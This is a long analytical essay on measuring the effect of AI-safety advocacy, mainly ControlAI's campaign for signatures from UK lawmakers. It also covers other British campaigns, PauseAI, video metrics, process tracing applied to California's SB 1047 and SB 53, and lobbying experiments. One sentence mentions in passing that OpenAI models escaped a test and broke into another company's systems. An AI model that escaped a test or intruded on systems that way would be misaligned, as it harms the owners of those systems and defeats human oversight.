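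Karnofsky suspects that a few enormous successes produce a large share of the good philanthropy does. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the farm research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States spent heavily on a legal movement whose success nobody could have predicted. If one such project can make up for many failures, Karnofsky argues, funders should avoid rules that would have excluded it, including requirements for strong evidence or a high chance of success. He would also rather give strong leaders money with few conditions than pay "unremarkable people" to carry out a plan the funder likes. ControlAI is asking donors for nearly the opposite, since it presents the ordinariness of its staff as a strength.

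Karnofsky chose his examples because they worked. He concedes this in a footnote, but replies that few prominent philanthropists were interested in those causes, so he was not selecting a few successes from a very large pool. Still, without counting the failures, nobody can work out how often such bets succeed. A funder's own record may not help much. If each of ten grants has a 10 per cent chance of success, there is a 35 per cent chance that all ten will fail, and the funder cannot then easily tell bad luck from bad judgement. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* later proposed a study to find the actual success rate, and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

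The foundation has since moved somewhat closer to ControlAI's approach. In *Hits-Based Giving*, an updated account of the policy, Coefficient Giving still accepts weak evidence and a low chance of success, but says it now tries to fund only groups with clear goals and outputs that outsiders can recognise. Its staff do not make a grant if they are unsure what success would look like. They also forecast a grant's chance of success and record how the forecasts turn out. Coefficient would presumably have wanted a clearer goal for MIRI's book than changing the conversation.

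One of the successes in that account also came from routine work. In 2016 the foundation began to support groups such as The Humane League, which pressed food companies, one after another, to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and over 2,700 companies have promised to do so. The idea was a gamble when the foundation first paid for it, and the campaigners then repeated it thousands of times. ControlAI's plan is similar. Its daily work is routine, but it estimates that with a budget of $50 million a year it would still have a 90 per cent chance of never getting the ban, so a donor who dislikes long odds should find it no more attractive than funding a book.

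### Judging advocates instead of plans

An older objection is that interim numbers may not be able to guide political work at all. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Teles and Schmitt, 2011) compares two well-funded American campaigns that used similar methods. One ended in the health care reform of 2010. The other sought to limit carbon emissions through tradable permits, but its bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck, so anyone who copied the health care campaign's methods might be copying something that had no effect.

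They also think political methods become less effective over time because opponents learn. Flooding Congress with telephone calls once signalled mass support, but it became almost useless when every cause did it. Public interest lawsuits lost some of their power after the 1970s, as the businesses and agencies they targeted organised their own defence. A written routine could be especially vulnerable to this, since people may keep following a script after it has stopped working.

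Interim goals can mislead in other ways. Teles and Schmitt describe campaigns that plan to win a national law by first gaining a certain number of sponsors or passing a minor bill. Funders like such plans because they resemble a business's path to profit. But a minor bill can persuade politicians that they have dealt with the problem, and an early victory can alert opponents. On this view, a lawmaker might sign and then do nothing more about superintelligence.

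ControlAI's staff expect few real opponents because almost nobody wants to die, whereas in most political fights one side gains what the other loses. They say that AI companies will lobby hard in any case, and that attempts to confuse people work less well when the danger is this simple. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that ControlAI's growth would provoke its enemies, but it depends on people accepting that the danger exists. A politician who doubts that superintelligence would cause extinction can oppose a ban for ordinary economic and military reasons.

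Teles and Schmitt advise funders to evaluate advocates rather than individual acts of advocacy. They look for *strategic capacity*, an organisation's ability to notice changes in politics, understand its opponents and adapt. Funders judge this by reading the organisation's work, knowing the people involved, and finding out whom policymakers and other advocates trust. Teles and Schmitt admit that such testimony is unreliable, since rivals are harsh, friends are kind, and all advocates exaggerate their own importance. They also recommend funding many different bets and judging them together over the longest period possible.

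They are writing about advocacy organisations rather than lone geniuses, and they warn funders against concentrating on the wisdom of senior leaders. One of their examples of a surprising success is MoveOn, an American campaign group whose main method was to get members to take small actions repeatedly. The process was scalable, but people doubted it for years because it did not look like the advocacy they knew.

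There is little evidence for their advice. Peter Levine, in *how to evaluate advocacy*, praises the paper but notes that it contains little data and rests on experience. Practising evaluators replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that there are methods between a randomised trial and an expert's instinct. They ask clients to explain how they expect change to happen, then return later to find out which assumption was wrong. *Assessing Advocacy*, also in the Review, lists nine conditions for funders to check, including good timing and effective champions, as an aid to expert judgement.

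Teles later drew a distinction that would let ControlAI keep its numbers. In an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, he said he was not "a complete measurement nihilist", and that as a donor he would want to see what a group measures to improve its own work. He worried that once donors start to look at the same figures, the exercise turns into an audit. ControlAI's advisers use its counts to judge whether last week's briefing worked, and the organisation uses the same counts in its appeal for $50 million.

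### Evidence that could decide it

When a reader asked how many meetings the third, fourth and fifth members of ControlAI's American team would get, its staff said they expected each to do at least as well as the existing members had at the same length of service, and probably better. Outsiders could check this prediction, and see whether beginners keep up, if ControlAI published each adviser's meetings and signatures along with their experience and connections. Results that cluster around one or two advisers would suggest that talent still matters a great deal. Better results from later recruits would be harder to interpret, because those recruits also benefit from a longer list of supporters and more alarming news. Comparing advisers who worked in the same country in the same month would remove most of that problem.

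ControlAI could also test how much it relies on the reputations of exceptional people. It could choose at random which briefings begin with the CAIS statement and which meeting requests mention Leahy, then compare the results. A large difference would mean that some of its routine's success depends on such people. If there were no difference, its claim to do without them would be much stronger.

The most useful evidence about books and statements would be a list of every serious attempt and its target, drawn up before anyone knew the results. Advisers could also ask lawmakers, before a briefing begins, where they first heard that AI might cause extinction. If many named the book, its two authors and their colleagues would have done in little more than a year what otherwise takes hundreds of meetings. ControlAI found that most lawmakers had never heard the argument, which suggests that few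 would name the book, although many of those meetings took place before it came out.

It would also help to know whether people who have had one great success are more likely than others to have another. Coefficient Giving calls the link between past and future performance one of its most consistent findings, but gives no figures. A donor who wants another success like the book should pay Yudkowsky and Soares to try again if the link is strong, or spread the money over a dozen unknown writers if it is weak. CAIS has not matched its 2023 statement, which is one piece of evidence that luck mattered, though it also has less reason to seek those signatures again now that it has them.

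## What do advocacy groups count, and what do the counts show?

Advocacy groups count what politicians do after hearing from them, and how many other people their message reaches. ControlAI's British campaign has an unusually detailed public record of what politicians did. In May 2026, lgonza and a co-author described the campaign in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* as a funnel with five steps: outreach, briefing, signature, public declaration and parliamentary action. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI also supplied part of the data and commented on a draft. The two disclose these ties and invite criticism, but most of the figures are ControlAI's own.

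### From a first email to a signature

In December 2024 ControlAI began writing to British lawmakers it did not know. By 5 May 2026 it had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 lawmakers had signed its statement. Of these, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords. That means about 46 MPs had signed, or 7 per cent of the Commons.

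The text opens by paraphrasing the CAIS statement on extinction risk. It then says that specialised AI helps science, medicine and public services, while superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. It concludes that Britain can have the benefits and reduce the risks if the government keeps its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

Signatories ask for less than ControlAI wants, since the statement does not mention a ban. The sentence about extinction describes what other people have said, so a lawmaker can sign without personally expecting a catastrophe. The claim about security is the only bold one that signatories make in their own name. lgonza and the co-author rate the commitment as "high", which seems generous for a Labour MP asking a Labour government to do what it had promised.

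ControlAI says that about one in two of the British lawmakers it briefs, or more exactly 48.5 per cent, go on to support the campaign. This *conversion rate*, the share of people at one step of a funnel who go on to the next, covers only lawmakers who did not support the campaign before their meeting. It leaves out anyone who signed by email, or in person before the meeting started. If ControlAI had briefed 160 lawmakers who had not yet signed, that rate would have produced about 78 signatures, and the other 47 would have come from people who signed without a briefing. This estimate is rough because ControlAI gives only a minimum for its number of meetings, but a sizeable minority of supporters seem to have signed as soon as someone asked them. Their signatures took the campaign very little effort, but do not show how persuasive the briefing is.

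The rate also covers only lawmakers who agreed to meet a small, unfamiliar group about a subject most of them had never heard of. They were probably more curious or more worried about technology than colleagues who ignored the email. One reader of ControlAI's results wondered whether ten times the money could win over 350 of the 650 MPs, a majority. Briefing all 650 at a rate of 48.5 per cent would win over 315, but only if the MPs who never replied are as receptive as those who did.

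The slowing pace of signatures gives some reason for doubt. The list had 112 names in February 2026, after about 14 months, or eight a month. It gained only 13 more by early May, or four to five a month. The most receptive lawmakers may have signed first. ControlAI had also begun to put more effort into getting supporters to act, which would slow signatures without indicating a problem. Monthly figures for briefings and signatures could help distinguish these explanations. A falling conversion rate would suggest that ControlAI was running out of receptive lawmakers, while a steady rate with fewer briefings would suggest that its staff had moved to other work.

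### From a signature to a bill

The reported total for the fourth step is 21 public declarations, which is harder to check than a list of names. If each declaration came from a different signatory, about one in six signatories had made one.

Some lawmakers do much more than sign a statement, but a count of names would give them no more weight than a peer who signed once and did nothing else. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, argued in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, during an AI summit in New Delhi in early 2026, that Britain should lead an international effort to pause this work. In March he raised superintelligence again in a Lords exchange about a government scheme for modifying the rules on AI (Parallel Parliament, *AI Growth Lab*, 2026).

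The last step is parliamentary action. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* lists two debates in the House of Lords, and in March 2026 ControlAI had another action to count: NC12, an amendment to a cyber security bill. Alex Sobel, the MP who later introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, drafted NC12 with ControlAI's input. It would have let ministers order a data centre or an AI system to shut down in an emergency that threatened infrastructure, national security or lives on a large scale, and required them to report every six months on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists eleven other sponsors: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. On 2 June Sobel told the Commons that there was "no big red button" for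 a dangerous data centre, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026).

MPs debated NC12 on 16 June alongside at least 17 other new clauses, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They never voted on it. They rejected the three amendments they did vote on and passed the bill, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones then proposed a similar power, as TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reported. By September the government had rejected it, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

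NC12 is a success if the group counts amendments tabled, but it failed to change the law. The number of sponsors is more informative than either measure, because sponsoring an amendment means defending a particular power and its drawbacks, while signing the general statement does not. Even if Sobel and all eleven sponsors had signed that statement, they would make up only about a quarter of the MPs on ControlAI's list.

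Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence followed on 8 September. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, calls it the first of its kind in the world. MPs are due to debate it for the first time at its second reading on 13 November 2026, but according to Mondaq it is unlikely to get much further without the government's support. More than 70 MPs and peers signed the letter asking the prime minister to back the bill. This is the best evidence so far that support can deepen, because ControlAI's statement doesn't call for a ban. If all of them were among the statement's 93 Westminster signatories in May, about three-quarters of that group had gone on to support a specific bill. But the letter also followed a summer in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into another company's systems, so the briefings may not be the main reason they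 signed.

### Is 125 signatures a lot?

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, which they chose for variety in method, size and subject. All eight are well known and fairly successful. The comparison therefore sets a demanding standard, but it cannot show what an ordinary campaign achieves.

Six of the eight sought support from members of a parliament. In the table below, the signatures, durations and staff numbers come from the comparison. The last two columns show signatures per year and per year of parliamentary staff time, calculated from the midpoint of each range.

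| Campaign | Signatures or members | Duration | Parliamentary staff | Per year | Per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | about 3 | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 45 | 30 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 1 year | 3–5 | 87 | 22 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 118 | 8 |
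| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (against net zero policies) | about 50 MPs | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | 17 | 13 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 9 | 2 |
| Results UK (cross-party groups) | 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 | 9 | 1 |

The remaining two are hard to compare with these. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in about two months, and Greenpeace collected more than 223,000 pledges from voters.

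lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI recruited lawmakers at or near the fastest rate, with "fewer resources and fewer advantages than any comparable campaign". Their own table contradicts the part about resources, since Zero Hour had fewer parliamentary staff and the People's Pledge had fewer staff overall. ControlAI was about twice as fast as Zero Hour per calendar year, but the two are level per staff-year. Even that depends on a guess. If Zero Hour had one person working on Parliament, it won 45 signatures per staff-year, and if it had two, it won 22. The figure also leaves out most of Zero Hour's volunteers and its 75,000 registered supporters, who put pressure on their own MPs.

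The choice of which signatures to count matters as much as the choice of denominator. Zero Hour's supporters are all at Westminster, and if ControlAI's supporters in the devolved legislatures are excluded, its rate falls to 23 per staff-year, compared with Zero Hour's 30. ControlAI's record with MPs, who have the most power to pass a law, is respectable but not exceptional. It and Zero Hour each recruited about 35 MPs a year, while the People's Pledge recruited 87.

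ControlAI did start from a weaker position. When it began, Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. Zero Hour launched after Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge had well-connected leaders, a sympathetic press and a poll showing 61 per cent support for a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. These are good reasons to think ControlAI's signatures were harder to win. But a new subject has no party line and few organised opponents, so a lawmaker risks little by signing. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party to vote for an EU referendum, while no supporter of ControlAI has yet had to choose between the campaign and their party.

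The Friends of the Earth campaign is the only one in the comparison with a law listed among its results. The 412 MPs who backed it had only signed an early day motion, a statement of opinion that MPs can sign with almost no effort. But they made up 64 per cent of the Commons, about 200,000 people had written to their MPs, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began. Even such easy signatures may matter a great deal if enough people add them.

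An election can also sharply reduce a group's parliamentary support. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs before the 2024 election and 49 after it. ControlAI is less exposed to such losses because its supporters come from several parties and about half of those at Westminster are peers, who don't stand for election.

### Cheap acts and costly ones

In February 2026 a sceptical reader counted 35 MPs among the 112 names then on ControlAI's list. The reader chose five of the MPs at random and searched online for what they had said about artificial intelligence. One, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, had given a speech about the dangers of superintelligence and the need for international cooperation. For the other four, the search found either nothing or only remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images and the effect of data centres on the climate. The reader also argued that 35 MPs'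 signatures on a statement critical of AI were not much of an achievement, because 33 MPs had backed a motion that same month calling for restrictions on AI chatbots that endanger mental health.

The sample is too small to prove that signatories rarely do anything else. Finding that one in five has spoken publicly is consistent with a true share anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 70 per cent. An online search can also miss speeches and written questions in the parliamentary record. Still, one in five is close to the one in six implied by ControlAI's own count, and Lake sponsored NC12 a month later. The chatbot motion is more troubling for ControlAI, though some other group may have worked hard for those 33 signatures.

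The person who designed ControlAI's approach replied that the 112 lawmakers' signatures supported the narrower claim that politicians were willing to hear about extinction and superintelligence, contrary to what policy experts had told the group. The designer added that the sceptic had overlooked the briefings and the two Lords debates. The sceptic answered that briefings are the group's own activity, and that the Lords have little power and debate five to ten subjects every working day.

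ControlAI is right about the narrower claim, since a lawmaker who signs has at least allowed the words "extinction" and "superintelligent AI" to appear above their name. But ControlAI also argued that its methods work better than those of other organisations, and the signatures are weak evidence for that. The sceptic noted that much of Lake's speech was about experiments by Apollo, which tests AI models and does not campaign for a ban.

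Another reader divided political acts into fake and real ones. The reader argued that someone can sign a vague statement after hearing about a problem once, but will pass a law that stops companies from earning a lot of money only if they have truly accepted the argument. ControlAI's designer did not find the distinction useful without an explanation of what makes an act real. He said the aim was a sequence of public acts that anyone can verify, each harder and more important than the last.

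A sequence like this is a better measure than a total if the group reports how many people have reached each step. For ControlAI in Britain, the steps would be signing the statement, speaking in public, sponsoring an amendment, asking the prime minister for a ban, and voting for one against the party's instructions. The numbers fall over the first few steps, as one would expect, but rise with the September letter. Nobody has reached the last step, because the Commons has not voted on any of these proposals.

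The sequence also leaves out ministers, who control most of what Parliament passes. In official records from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other industry supporters, and about one with ControlAI. They concede that the comparison is uneven, because ControlAI concentrates on ordinary MPs and peers. Even so, the gap may help explain how a campaign can steadily gain signatures while the government's answer stays the same.

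### Messages, marches and media coverage

Measures of public reach are easier to inflate. The simplest is the *impression*, which is counted each time a screen displays an item, whether or not anyone reads it. ControlAI reports 18 media publications resulting from its work and 14 videos made with people who have more than 20 million subscribers in total. Many of those subscribers will not have watched the videos, and the total doesn't depend on how many did.

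Messages to lawmakers require at least some effort. ControlAI reports more than 160,000 of them from over 30,000 people in Britain and the United States, or about five each. lgonza and the co-author estimate that more than 10,000 emails from its British subscribers led directly to between five and ten signatures. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with roughly one for every two briefings. The emails take staff little work once the tool exists, so they may still be worth sending, but the number sent is a very poor measure of the result.

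PauseAI would object to judging emails by signatures. It thinks briefings often leave politicians convinced but inactive, because no voters are pressing them to act. At its conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, the Belgian MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but asked for more public support. PauseAI therefore wants to build a body of voters visible to politicians. It borrows its standard from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that political leaders notice a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment.

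By that standard, PauseAI's record is mixed. It says its London march in February 2026, with about 300 people, was the largest AI safety protest so far. That is small for a street protest, and PauseAI organised it with groups that worry about present-day harms, so not everyone came to demand a pause. PauseAI says the others came to support one at an assembly afterwards. Twelve of its national chapters ran a joint campaign that produced thousands of emails, and eight MEPs attended the conference. About 200 people apply to volunteer each month, which shows interest but not how many remain active six months later. The French chapter's more than 100 paying members are better evidence of commitment, because membership costs them money.

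PauseAI cannot yet show much of a trend because it could not track how many people took part in a campaign until it began using a new email tool in 2026. It acknowledges that most of its visible results from early 2026 were planned before it reorganised, so they cannot show whether the new structure works.

### Minutes of video

Video provides better data, because YouTube records how long people watch. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a common unit, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute per dollar. To calculate it, they multiply the minutes that people spent watching a channel by three weights, then divide by the cost:

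- *Audience* is 1 for an average human being and higher for people with more influence or better prospects of helping. It normally lies between 0.1 and 100, but could reach a billion for a video seen only by the US president.
- *Fidelity* is how well a video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early maker of videos about AI safety.
- *Alignment* is how far the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear. It runs from 1 to −1, so a video that urges faster AI development would count against its maker.

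When creators did not share their data, Abramovitch and Chen assumed that viewers watched a third of each video. They added the value of unpaid work to the cost and subtracted advertising income. They estimated that good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying YouTube to promote an existing video would buy about eight unadjusted minutes per dollar.

The result depends heavily on the weights. Miles's videos had cost an estimated $1 million and attracted about 32 million minutes of viewing, or 32 minutes per dollar. His audience weight of 12 raises this to about 380 before the other weights are applied. With the weight of 4 they gave the audience of Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, the figure would be about 126. They published the spreadsheet so that readers could insert their own values.

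The data were shaky too. One creator of short clips complained that his published score of 18 should be 389, because it understated his viewing time by a factor of ten and put his costs at $24,000 instead of $8,000. Abramovitch replied that the true cost was $26,000, because the creator had also worked for weeks without pay, and that ignoring unpaid work would let people improve their scores by not paying themselves. Counting unpaid work is sensible, but if the creator was right about viewing time and Abramovitch about cost, the score would be about 120, nearly seven times the published figure.

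Other critics thought the unit measured the wrong thing. Percy pointed out that YouTube cannot show whether viewers understood a video, changed their minds or behaved differently, and suggested that the study was really about cost per view. Lucia wanted to follow the chain further, from money to videos to viewers to some change in the world. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* accepts the three weights but argues that minutes are the wrong proxy if the aim is to get people to act. Sign-ups are closer to action, and some channels try to turn viewers into newsletter subscribers, but a subscriber may only read the newsletter.

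Abramovitch and Chen did not think their study should cause large shifts in funding. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* uses a similar figure with less caution. It advertises three months of paid work for twenty people on the grounds that each dollar buys about 120 minutes of attention, which it calls "remarkable efficiency". The figure does not show that new creators would do as well as established ones, or what viewers do after watching.

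Abramovitch did find some evidence that viewers act on what they watch. He asked about 50 people which AI safety video-makers they watched, and everyone named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos, although his viewing figures were not especially high. The people he asked already knew the field, so their answers cannot be used to estimate what share of Miles's viewers changed career. Training programmes could find out more by asking every applicant what first interested them in AI safety, and whether they would have applied without it.

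## How can a law or a shift in opinion be credited to a campaign?

In politics, many groups try to influence the same people at once. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Companies and their trade groups did 82 per cent of the hiring. When Congress passes or drops a bill on AI, many organisations can truthfully say they asked for that result.

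Tanglis and O'Grady claim that this lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their evidence is that the number of lobbyists rose steeply while Congress did little. But Congress also did little in 2022, when only 1,332 lobbyists worked on these subjects, so the count is not enough to show that the extra lobbyists made the difference. A campaigner who holds briefings, sees a law pass and takes the credit reasons the same way.

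Opposition can also hide a campaign's effect. If a campaign wins over 20 legislators and an industry group wins back the same 20, the final vote will suggest that neither did anything. Advocates who depend on donations have a motive to claim credit, although some claim too little. Transformer gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand home insulation and later declared that they had failed. Researchers at Social Change Lab credited the protests with making insulation a prominent issue, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy.

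### Working backwards from a result

An evaluator who starts work after a law has passed can begin with *contribution analysis*, a method that the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed. The evaluator writes out the campaign's theory of change, collects evidence for each link, lists other possible causes, and looks for more evidence where the account is weakest. The evaluator can then judge whether the campaign plausibly helped, but not how much. A good writer could often produce an equally plausible account for a rival group.

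*Process tracing* is stricter, because the evaluator decides in advance what evidence each explanation should have left. A *hoop test* looks for evidence that must exist if the explanation is true. For example, a group that claims to have persuaded a minister must have reached the minister before the decision. If it did not, the evaluator can discard the claim, according to BetterEvaluation (2024), which publishes guidance for evaluators. Passing the test proves little, because other groups will have reached the minister too. A *smoking-gun test* looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain in any other way, such as a memo in which the minister cites the group's briefing as the reason for the decision. Few ministers write such memos, so failing to find one only slightly weakens the claim.

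Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose the evaluator begins 50 per cent confident that the group persuaded the minister. Early contact is 95 per cent likely if the claim is true and 50 per cent likely if it is false. Finding early contact raises the evaluator's confidence to 66 per cent, and confirming there was none lowers it to 9 per cent. The memo is 20 per cent likely if the claim is true and 1 per cent likely if it is false. Finding it raises confidence to 95 per cent, while a search that finds nothing lowers confidence only to 45 per cent.

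BetterEvaluation warns that evidence that both confirms one explanation and rules out the others is rare. Evaluators at the World Bank still recommend process tracing for advocacy and other work that they cannot test by experiment. *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns* (Punton and Welle, 2015) examines an early application of the method to Oxfam's campaign for universal health care in Ghana. Hutchings and Bowman report in *APC Week* that Oxfam's British branch also chose at random which of its mature projects to evaluate each year. This stops staff from putting forward only their successes, and AI safety groups could easily copy it.

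An easier check is the base rate, meaning how often the same result happens anyway. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) followed 16 bills to help military veterans in one Southern US legislature, nine of which became law. A group that had supported all 16 could have announced nine victories in one session, though bills like these may often pass anyway. AI bills are too new and too varied for a reliable base rate. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) notes that even for older subjects, few studies connect lobbying with what happens to bills, partly because few legislatures record which organisations took a position on each one.

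### From a veto to a law in California

In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable disasters, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill's three sponsors (in California, groups that ask a legislator to carry a bill and often help write it) were the advocacy arm of CAIS, the youth-led group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

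Newsom also announced that a group of experts would advise him on rules for advanced AI. Their final report, in June 2025, favoured more disclosure by companies, evaluation by outsiders and protection for whistleblowers. By then Wiener had introduced SB 53, which at first had only two main elements, both from the vetoed bill: protection for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster. In July he added disclosure rules that drew on the experts' report, and Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

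The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It leaves out SB 1047's general duty of care and shutdown requirement. The July text would have required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final vote. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the new bill too, with the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it, and OpenAI urged Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules.

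Several parties can therefore claim a share of SB 53. The table sets out what process tracing would require of four possible claims.

| Claim | Hoop test | Smoking gun | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sponsor wrote the disclosure rules | It worked with Wiener's office before July 2025 | A dated draft whose unusual wording reappears in the bill | Wiener's staff adapted the experts' report |
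| Anthropic's endorsement secured the signature | Newsom was still undecided when it came | A memo from his staff giving it as a reason to sign | The bill already followed his own experts' advice |
| Business opposition removed the audits | Opponents objected to them before the cut | A message offering to soften opposition in return | Wiener expected Newsom to dislike them |
| The campaign for SB 1047 led to SB 53 | The experts began work after the bill, not before | A record that Newsom appointed them because of it | He would have sought advice on AI anyway |

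The sponsors probably pass their hoop test, since sponsorship normally involves work on the text. Distinguishing one sponsor's contribution from another's would require their drafts and emails, many of which the sponsors hold and could publish with dates. The legislature's committee analyses list supporters and opponents, and lobbying reports show who paid whom, but neither shows who changed anyone's mind. The claim about Anthropic is the weakest of the four, because Newsom had a good reason to sign without its help. He could present the law as the result of a process he had started.

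In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. SB 53 might never have passed if the ban had survived, so everyone who fought the ban, including people outside California, can also claim some credit for the law. The same was true of both groups in the invented case of the briefings and the constituents' letters.

Whether SB 1047 was a partial success depends mostly on the claim in the last row of the table. The sequence of events supports that claim. Newsom named his experts when he vetoed the bill, and parts of its text reappeared in SB 53. A governor who rejects a prominent safety bill also has a political reason to offer something in its place. Without records from his office, I consider the claim at most probable, but it is hard to believe that he would have appointed the same experts in the same week for unrelated reasons.

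Claims that a defeat was a partial success also tend to omit its downsides. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's strongest provisions, and the largest companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mainly makes existing promises enforceable. Opponents may also have learned to organise from the fight over SB 1047. In August 2025 investors and executives, including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million, according to Transformer. Even if no law had followed the veto, supporters of SB 1047 could have said that the bill raised awareness. Claims of partial success can be tested only if campaigners state, soon after a defeat, what they expect it to lead to and by when.

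### Experiments on lawmakers

A randomised experiment avoids much of this detective work, because chance decides which lawmakers a campaign approaches. In 2011 a coalition in Michigan was campaigning for a law against bullying in schools. In *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, Bergan (2015) describes how he and Rick Cole randomly assigned state legislators to receive either no calls from constituents or about 22, 33 or 65. A consulting firm phoned voters, read them a description of the bill, and connected those who agreed to help directly to their legislator's office.

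Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Assigning more calls to a legislator made no further detectable difference. The groups were small because the Michigan legislature has only 148 seats. The bill also had little publicity and no clear party line, and Bergan expects a smaller effect on prominent, divisive subjects.

*Writing your representatives*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also cites an earlier trial in New Hampshire, where about three messages per legislator raised support by 20 points. The essay uses the two trials to estimate that getting a bill passed would cost about $3.1 million in California, and $58 million for a federal law like SB 53. These estimates are based on the change in votes per message, but in Michigan 65 calls worked no better than 22. The first few messages may have nearly all the effect,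 in which case an average per message is a poor guide to what a larger campaign would achieve. The essay itself warns that nobody could secure a law just by paying for more messages.

Experiments with lobbyists have been less encouraging. Camp and colleagues ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, involving 81, 210, 206 and 196 legislators. In the first, a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well briefed randomly chosen members in person about some of the 16 veterans' bills. He met 22 of the 24 assigned to him. After adjustment for differences between the bills, the estimated effect of his briefings on the rate of co-sponsorship was −1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 3. In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges sent research by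 email or post and asked for supportive tweets, but none of these had a detectable effect.

Camp and colleagues report that the same information did increase support when a member of the legislature's staff delivered it. Support was 27 per cent, against 16 per cent in the control group, but the staff member happened to have more of the popular bills. Adjusting for this reduces the effect to 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, which is also compatible with no effect. They suggest that lawmakers trust neutral staff more than advocates, which is reasonable, but this experiment only weakly supports it.

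ControlAI's briefings introduce an unfamiliar subject, whereas the lobbyists in both kinds of trial supplied details about bills that others had already drafted. Lobbying may matter more at the earlier stage. Still, the veteran's result shows that a conversion rate can mislead without a comparison group. About 13 per cent of the legislator-and-bill pairs assigned to him ended in co-sponsorship, which he could have reported as his success rate, but the rate was 16 per cent where nobody had briefed the legislator.

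Even getting a meeting can depend on campaign donations as well as the message. Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* reports an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members who had all donated to campaigns. The request mentioned the donations to some offices, chosen at random, and senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when it did. A group with rich supporters could therefore report more meetings than a poorer group with a better argument.

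### Experiments on messages

Researchers can randomise messages to the public more easily, and with far larger samples. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about existential risk, immediate harms such as bias, or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. All groups then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

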